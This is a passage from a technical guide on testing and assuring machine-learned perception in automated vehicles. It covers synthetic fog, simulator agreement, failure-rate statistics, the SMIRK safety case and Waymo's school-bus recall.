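Most of these tests use altered images or simulators because testers can't schedule fog or safely stage hundreds of near collisions. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) attributes the gap between synthetic and real images to differences in the objects' appearance, the surroundings, the sensor, the background and the composition of the scene. A haze filter changes only one of these, and may not do so accurately. In *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026), detectors trained on synthetic fog did slightly worse on real fog than one trained only in clear weather. This result is about training, but if synthetic fog doesn't prepare a detector for real fog, a good test score on synthetic fog is also weak evidence of how the detector will perform in real fog.

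Altering only the camera images can also make the rest of the car look more reliable than it is. For example, if the team adds fog to the images but leaves the lidar data clear, the test will overstate the reliability of a backup that depends on lidar. In Panwar and colleagues' model, a lidar's laser light crosses the fog twice, so when visibility is 100 metres, 30% of the light from an object 40 metres away reaches the camera but only 9% of the laser light returns to the lidar. Radar is almost unaffected because its waves are much longer than the droplets are wide.

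In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) ran 592 scenarios in both a simple and a detailed whole-vehicle simulator. For the driving system Autoware Mini, the simple simulator supplied exact obstacle positions and used a basic model of the car's motion, while the detailed one simulated the lidar and the physics. The two simulators gave the same result on whether the car was safe in 78.5% of the Autoware Mini scenarios and 62.3% of the scenarios for FrenetiX, a motion planner.

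Those percentages are weak evidence that the two simulators agree on failures, because most of the agreement was on safe scenarios. The published breakdown is slightly inconsistent, but on any reading, at most about a quarter of each simulator's failures also occurred in the other. Labelling every scenario safe would have matched the detailed simulator's results more often than the simple simulator did.

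Sorokin and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict where the simple and detailed simulators would agree, and used the simple one only there. This approach found about twice as many failures as using the detailed simulator alone. However, when they reran a sample of emergency-braking scenarios that had passed in the simple simulator, 20% failed in the detailed one. The simple simulator is therefore useful for exploring scenarios, but a pass in it should not be used as evidence in a safety case. The detailed simulator also needs to be checked by repeating some of its scenarios on a test track, including several in which it predicts a failure.

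Incomplete records can mislead a team as much as unrealistic images can. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, from August 2026, uses "fidelity" to mean how complete the records are and does not test simulated images. Its low-fidelity data give the number of failures but not which were false alarms and which were misses.

The study is a mathematical analysis of a safety monitor that makes a long series of decisions, with unknown probabilities of a false alarm and a miss. An assessor states a few prior beliefs, here 90% confidence that the total error rate is at most about 10⁻¹⁰. The calculation then finds the lowest confidence that any probability distribution fitting those beliefs would give after the test. Four theorems cover logs that record failure types and logs that don't, each under a weaker belief that sets a minimum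 for the total error rate and a stronger one that sets a minimum for each type.

With no failures, the missing detail makes no difference, and all four theorems require the same number of decisions for 95% confidence. In the next case, the monitor makes about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions and then fails once.

| What the log records | Further correct decisions needed to regain 95% confidence |
|---|---|
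| Failures without their type | About 10¹⁰ |
| Failures by type, stronger belief | About 10¹³ |
| Failures by type, weaker belief | No number is enough |

For a million cars each making 20 decisions a second, the first row requires about 8 minutes of driving per car and the second about 140 hours. The assessor with the less detailed log therefore thinks the evidence is about a thousand times easier to collect. The beliefs and targets are illustrative, so the exact factor won't carry over to a real project. To avoid this error, every stress test should record misses and false alarms separately from the start, which takes little effort.

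If the monitor stops the car, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so deciding whether the stop was a false alarm may require a simulation. Because the calculation treats the resulting labels as correct, an inaccurate simulator could distort even an assessment based entirely on real driving.

### Why a search does not measure a failure rate

The share of runs that end in failure depends on how the search chose them, as with DriveFI's targeted faults. In the truck experiment, the same planner crashed in 94.6% of runs under adaptive stress testing and in none under random sampling.

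Other results show the same effect. In three-hour searches, Sorokin and colleagues found that 20% of emergency-braking tests ended in failure with the detailed simulator alone, and 60% with their combined method. In *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), changing the search method raised the number of failures from 12 to 52 per 100 highway scenarios. A change in the failure count is therefore evidence that the car has become better or worse only if the search stayed the same.

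A team can sometimes correct for the search by weighting each run. Let p(x) be the probability of scenario x on the road and q(x) the probability that the search chose it. Then

failure rate on the road ≈ (1/N) × Σ p(x) / q(x), summing over the failed runs among all N runs

Suppose a dangerous situation occurs in one in 10,000 encounters on the road, but in 90% of the runs in a search. Of 300 runs, 270 contain the situation, and 135 of those fail. The other 30 are ordinary encounters without a failure, so the search's failure rate is 45%. To estimate the failure rate on the road, each failed run is weighted by the situation's frequency on the road divided by its frequency in the search, which is 0.0001 / 0.9, or about 0.00011. The estimate is 135 × 0.00011 / 300, or about 5 failures in 100,000 encounters.

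Even this estimate covers only the danger that the search explored. By the 3/n rule, after 30 ordinary runs without a failure, the failure rate in ordinary encounters could still be as high as 10%, which is 2,000 times the estimate. The team needs a separate and much larger random sample of ordinary driving to rule out a rate so far above the estimate.

The correction also requires both probabilities, p and q. The team can estimate p from the operational profile, which is itself uncertain. But q is often unavailable, because a learning search changes how it chooses scenarios as it runs, and an evolutionary search generates new scenarios from old ones. The sum also omits any failure that the search had no chance of choosing.

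Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, suggest a different use for the result, as an upper bound on the probability of any other failure. The bound holds only if the search has found the most likely failure, and the truck experiment suggests that it may have settled on a less likely one. The bound also applies to each path separately, and the probabilities of the paths add up. If the most likely path to a collision has a probability of 10⁻⁹, ten million others at 10⁻¹⁰ each would bring the total to about one in a thousand.

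To estimate a rate, the team again needs random sampling. The truck had no collisions in Warner and colleagues' 2,000 runs, so under their error model it collides in at most about 0.15% of such cut-ins, at 95% confidence. If a truck met six of these cut-ins an hour, that bound would allow up to one collision about every 110 hours, far more than a target of 10⁻⁸ per hour.

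## Deciding whether the evidence is enough

After testing, someone has to accept or reject the result, usually an assessor who did not work on the design. The assessor receives the requirements, the test reports and an argument that connects them. For a learned component, the test reports almost always contain failures.

### Failed tests that nobody can fully fix

Salay and Czarnecki point out that such reports fit badly with clause 9.4.3 of ISO 26262. Under that clause, every failed software test is serious because a programmer can correct any error on a known input.

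If a detector misses 40 of 1,000 pedestrians in a test, its developers can add those 40 images to the training data, and the next version will probably find most of those people. But those images can then no longer be used to test the detector, and it will miss other pedestrians in a fresh set of 1,000.

Salay and Czarnecki propose setting a maximum error rate, based on the safety requirement and its ASIL, and testing until the component stays below it. Their second proposal, for when developers cannot get the rate low enough, is to rely on the architecture around the component to reduce the remaining errors.

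The objection to accepting an error rate is that a network's errors are systematic, as Pai notes, and chance only decides which inputs the network receives. A detector with a 1% miss rate might occasionally miss all kinds of people, or it might never detect anyone in a wheelchair. The network may therefore endanger the same people every time, whereas a random hardware fault endangers whoever happens to be there.

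An assessor who accepts a residual failure rate should also look at the individual failures. Reviewing 40 misses takes an afternoon. If most of them share a cause, such as dark clothing, the team should treat that cause as a separate hazard with its own limit.

The objection to relying on the architecture is that someone must show that the protection works. In the earlier example of a driverless car, detection was allowed to fail in at most one in five million encounters with pedestrians. If the network fails in one in 10,000, a second braking path must catch 99.8% of those failures. Proving this with 95% confidence takes about 1,500 real failures, and the second path must catch them all. The car would need 15 million encounters to produce that many failures, which would take 150 million hours at one encounter every ten hours.

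The team can avoid most of this driving by deleting pedestrians from the detector's output and checking whether the second path brakes. It has to delete them under the conditions where the network misses people, because those conditions may affect both paths.

### What a test without failures proves

The earlier figure of 59 independent images for 95% recall at 95% confidence comes from the probability that a network misses no signs. A network with true recall R finds all of n independent signs with probability Rⁿ. For a recall of 95% and 59 signs, this is 0.95⁵⁹ = 0.0485. A network with a recall of 95% or less therefore has under a 5% chance of finding all 59.

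The same reasoning applies to a rate per hour. A system that fails λ times per hour runs for T hours without failure with probability e^(−λT), which drops to 5% when T is about 3/λ. For a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, T is about 300 million hours. Each failure during the test increases the number of hours required.

| Failures during the test | Independent signs for 95% recall | Hours for a rate of 10⁻⁸ |
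|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 300 million |
| 1 | 93 | 474 million |
| 2 | 124 | 630 million |
| 3 | 153 | 775 million |

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, was covering about two million miles a week in October 2025, according to NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator. At an assumed average of 20 mph (32 km/h), that is 100,000 hours a week. Driving 300 million hours at that pace would take 58 years.

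The sign test needs only 59 signs, but it is hard to pass. A network with a true recall of 96% meets the requirement, yet has only a 9% chance of finding all 59. If it fails, its developers will be tempted to retrain it slightly and test again. Suppose they test 20 versions, each on 59 fresh signs, and every version has a recall of only 94%. The chance that at least one passes is about 41%. An assessor therefore needs to know how many versions the team tested, including the ones it rejected. A larger test that allows a few misses is more likely to pass a good network, but the team needs to fix the test's size in advance.

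All of these numbers hold only if the samples are independent. In Pai's aircraft example, the camera takes 12 images of each sign, so a tester who counts images reaches 59 after five signs. But the network tends to get either all or none of these near-identical images right, so five signs without a miss support a recall of only 55%. The tester needs 59 different signs, chosen to represent the roads, weather and times of day in which the system will operate.

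### A safety case, followed through SMIRK

No single test covers all of this, so the team needs a safety case to show how the evidence fits together. AMLAS, the University of York method, divides the safety case for a learned component into six stages and requires 34 documents and other results. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* applies the whole method to SMIRK, the open-source system that brakes for pedestrians in a simulator.

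| Stage | What the team has to show | In SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Which safety requirements the component must meet | Brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent |
| Requirements | That the component's own requirements follow from these | Limits on misses, false detections and position errors |
| Data | That the data meet the data requirements | 4,928 scenes with eight human figures and 100 with basic shapes |
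| Learning | That the model meets its requirements on internal test data | Tests on two figures that the model was not trained on |
| Verification | That it also does so on data nobody used in development | Tests by another company on three further figures |
| Deployment | That the complete system works | 38 simulated scenarios, each repeated with small random changes |

Each stage ends in an argument of its own, so an assessor can question the data without first having to understand the network.

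SMIRK's main protection against unnecessary braking is an anomaly detector, a second network that checks for unfamiliar objects. It compresses the part of the image around the object to about 3% of its size and then reconstructs it. Because the developers trained it only on their training images, it reconstructs other things poorly. If the reconstruction differs too much from the original, SMIRK classes the object as unfamiliar and does not brake for it, whatever later images show. The developers switched this check off for objects closer than 10 metres, where it could not reliably tell a cylinder from a person.

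These are the results on the verification data.

| Requirement | Limit | Pedestrian detector alone | With the anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with more than one miss, within 80 m | 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The pedestrian detector alone produced too many false detections to meet its limit. Adding the anomaly detector brought them within the limit but caused almost eighteen times as many misses at close range. SMIRK also failed the third requirement as written, although the testers concluded that it met every requirement. The test report marks the third as passed because the test allowed 3% of sequences to fail, three times as many as the requirement allows.

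### The road worker

A more serious problem is that most of the misses added by the anomaly detector involved one type of pedestrian. The three figures in the verification data are a woman in business clothes, a child and a male road worker. Of the 2,762 added misses, 2,546 were of the road worker. The anomaly detector probably rejected him because the figures in the training data wore only casual or business clothes.

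Within 50 metres, the published counts imply that SMIRK missed the road worker in about 9% of images, which is above the 7% limit. The average is only 3.2% because SMIRK found the other two figures almost every time. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* describes children as the most difficult group and shows that SMIRK meets the limits for them, but with the anomaly detector switched on, SMIRK does much worse on the road worker at close range.

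In the system tests, SMIRK braked in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s (58 km/h), and the recorded impact speed was 15.99 m/s. More than a second must have passed before the impact, and even gentle braking at 3 m/s² would have reduced the speed by about 3 m/s in that time. Either the brakes responded very late or the record is wrong. The scenario still counts as a pass because the criterion required only that SMIRK start to brake.

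The evidence also comes from a single simulator. The verification data contain 208,884 images but only three people. Even if SMIRK had worked perfectly for three people chosen at random, it could still fail for up to 63% of the population, at 95% confidence. The simulated scenes contain only scripted objects, so SMIRK was never tested with a dog, a bin or a poster of a person. All pedestrians share one radar signature. The operating conditions are clear daylight on a rural road with no other traffic.

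SMIRK's developers state most of these limits and warn against using the system in a real vehicle. They also published their data, requirements and detailed results, so an outsider can find the problem with the road worker, something few commercial safety cases allow.

### Writing the objections into the argument

*How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge et al., 2021) reviewed 217 papers on the subject and found no method that a third party could use to certify such a system. AMLAS was published the same year, and ISO/PAS 8800 in 2024. Both help a team organise its evidence, but a team that wants to pass will tend to collect evidence that supports its claims.

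Assurance 2.0, a framework by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, tries to counter this. For each claim, the team lists "defeaters", which are reasons the claim might be false. It must then refute each one or openly accept it as a remaining risk. For SMIRK, a defeater could have been that the anomaly detector rejects real people who look unusual. Answering it would have required results for each figure with the anomaly detector switched on, and the road worker's results would have stood out.

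In *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), from the University of Warwick and Wayve, build on Assurance 2.0. Wayve develops end-to-end driving software, and they apply their framework to such a system. They consider AMLAS too focused on development and too dependent on manual work. Their framework divides the case into three phases, covering requirements, verification and validation, and the time after release. It examines each step of each phase under six headings from factory quality control: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. Spreadsheet templates record the claims, evidence and defeaters, and software is meant to draw the diagrams from them.

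The grid makes it harder to forget a whole subject, such as who responds when a car requests remote help. But a team can fill in every cell and still miss an objection that matters, so Chen and colleagues seem to claim too much when they present the grid as a way to make a safety case complete. The defeaters are probably more useful than the grid, especially if people outside the development team write them.

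### Whether a network can have an ASIL

The assessor also has to decide how much weight to give careful development and how much to give measured performance. ISO 26262 relies on careful development for software. According to Pai, aviation's software guidelines are likewise deliberately based on a rigorous process for finding and correcting mistakes rather than on failure probabilities.

There is a good case for considering the development process as well as test results. Testing cannot demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour for any component. Test results also depend on the process behind them. If the training data contained near-copies of the test images, a measured recall of 99% means very little, and only a review of how the team handled its data will reveal the overlap.

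The case for measurement is that nobody knows what error rate a given process produces in a network. Dong and colleagues therefore argue that learned components need explicitly probabilistic claims. SMIRK supports their argument. Although its team formally inspected the requirements, kept the verification data separate and had another company run the tests, the system still exceeded its limit for one of three people. But the overall miss rate didn't reveal this, so the team needed both the right measurements and a process that required someone to look at them.

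Pai expects aviation authorities to require both a level of development rigour and a numerical target for learned components. That seems right for cars too, and it affects what an ASIL can mean. A team can claim that the computer and the code that runs the network meet ASIL B in the ordinary way. It can also claim that it developed the network with the methods it agreed with the assessor for an ASIL B requirement. But it should not call the network "an ASIL B network", because a customer would take this to mean that the network's errors are as rare as those of conventional ASIL B software, which nobody has shown.

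A more honest claim for emergency braking would include the ASIL of the requirement, the process the team followed, and a measured result, such as at most one late detection in 1,000 encounters at 95% confidence within the stated ODD. It would also explain what happens when detection is late. If a driver is responsible for braking, an assessor could reasonably accept this claim. In a driverless vehicle, where the same requirement has ASIL D, one late detection in 1,000 encounters is far too many, and the decision depends on the evidence for the independent braking path.

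### Changes that reopen the case

Acceptance applies to one version of the system, in one ODD, with the mix of situations the team assumed. Any of these can change after release.

| Change | What it reopens | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Developers retrain the network | All limits on its errors, and the settings of any monitor | Component tests for each situation on fresh data, fault injection into the new weights, complete encounters in the vehicle |
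| Engineers change the tracking, prediction or planning software | Which perception errors lead to harm | All vehicle tests that depend on the changed output |
| The carmaker moves or replaces the camera | Data requirements and position limits | Component tests on images from the new camera, including fog and glare |
| The network moves to another computer or a lower numerical precision | Timing limits and hardware failure rates | Back-to-back comparison, overload tests, fault injection |
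| The fleet enters a new city | The ODD and the mix of situations | Checks of the data set, tests on local recordings |
| Field data show more misses or a different mix | The assumptions behind the error limits | Recalculated error rates, tests of the affected situations |

Retraining needs care because the average can improve while some cases get worse. Suppose a new version misses 30 of 1,000 pedestrians where the old one missed 40. It may have fixed 25 misses and introduced 15 new ones. The team should examine those 15 before release, since they could all be children. The team also needs fresh test data for each release.

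Drift is hard to detect because a car does not record the pedestrians it never detected. Salay and Czarnecki suggest collecting inputs for which the network's confidence was low and using them to improve the data set. This takes little effort, but it leaves out the errors the network makes with high confidence. To find those as well, a team can have people label a random sample of recordings with the help of radar or lidar. If the usual miss rate is 4%, a monthly sample of 1,000 pedestrians will contain roughly 28 to 52 misses by chance alone, so a month with 60 is worth investigating.

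A team can also respond to field data by restricting the ODD. NHTSA describes a recall over Waymo software that could let a vehicle slow down for standing water on faster roads and then drive into it. Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy, and all affected vehicles had these changes by 20 April 2026.

### Waymo and the stopped school buses

An earlier recall shows how a change in one part of the software can create a hazard in another. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus flashing its red lights and wait until the lights go off. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted on 10 December 2025, 3,067 vehicles had software that could make them stop for such a bus and then drive on too early.

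Waymo's software already had a feature for making way for buses and other priority vehicles, and the filing mentions no trouble with it before August. The release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do next. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a waiting car as blocking the school bus, and the car drove past the bus. The filing doesn't state whether the new prediction method was learned. In either case, a test of the prediction software alone could have shown an improvement, even though the change led some cars to pass school buses.

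| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the August release widely |
| 22 September | First known event, which Waymo finds through field monitoring |
| October | Engineers investigate a rise in such events and identify the cause |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to deploy a correction outside its normal schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | All affected vehicles receive the correction |
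| 2 December | Waymo decides to conduct a recall |

Waymo linked the fault to 12 traffic citations between 25 September and 14 November, and reported no collisions. At two million miles a week, that is one citation per 1.2 million miles. At that rate, ordinary test driving would have needed about 3.6 million miles for a 95% chance of at least one such event, though the true distance is probably shorter because not every event would have led to a citation. A few dozen staged encounters with a stopped bus might have revealed the fault before release. To think of staging them, the test team would have had to recognise that a change in prediction affects every requirement to stay stationary.

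The correction did not end the problem. According to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, the Austin school district in Texas reported 19 violations, five of them after Waymo's letter of 5 November reassuring the district about software updates. Some of the cars involved in those five may not have had the update yet, since the rollout lasted until 17 November.

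That explanation cannot account for an event on 12 January 2026. NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a Waymo car that stopped correctly for a bus in Austin and queried a remote assistant about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The software had detected uncertainty and handed the decision to a person, as many safety concepts propose, and the person made the mistake. Remote assistants are part of the safety architecture, so the team needs to measure how often they answer wrongly and determine what the car does when an answer contradicts its sensor data.

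On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo had reported the remedy complete (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026). That is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it, and schools were closed for part of that time.

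Waymo could have decided in advance what evidence would show that the remedy worked. For example, to show that its cars wrongly pass a stopped school bus in at most one in 1,000 encounters, it would need about 3,000 recorded encounters without a violation. A large fleet could collect these fairly quickly during the school year.

### Signs of a weak case

An assessor rarely has time to recalculate everything, but the problems below are quick to check for. Several of them occur in otherwise careful work.

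| Sign | Example | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can trace a threshold to a hazard | SMIRK's required detection rate of 93% comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance | The calculation that leads from permitted harm to the number |
| The test is easier than the requirement | SMIRK's limit on repeated misses is 1%, but its test allows 3% | The two texts side by side |
| Test data influenced development | Four of SMIRK's 25 pedestrian scenarios use a figure from the training data | A record of who used which data, and for which decisions |
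| The report contains only averages | SMIRK's overall miss rate hides the road worker | Results for each group and situation, with all monitors switched on |
| The tester counted images | 59 images can come from five signs | The number of separate encounters |
| Nobody tested the monitor | Skoglund and colleagues left the effectiveness of their battery monitor to later work | The share of real network errors it catches, and the harm it causes |
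| A test can pass despite a crash | SMIRK passes a scenario once it starts to brake | Collisions and impact speeds |

Some of these problems, such as a missing breakdown by group, take a day to fix. Contaminated test data takes more work because the team has to record and label new data. A threshold without a derivation can be worse, because the network may not be able to meet the correct threshold.

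The assessor can also accept the system for a narrower use than the team requested. If SMIRK were a real product, the team could exclude roadworks from the ODD until they had trained both networks on people in work clothes. The car would then need a reliable way to recognise roadworks, which the team would also have to test.
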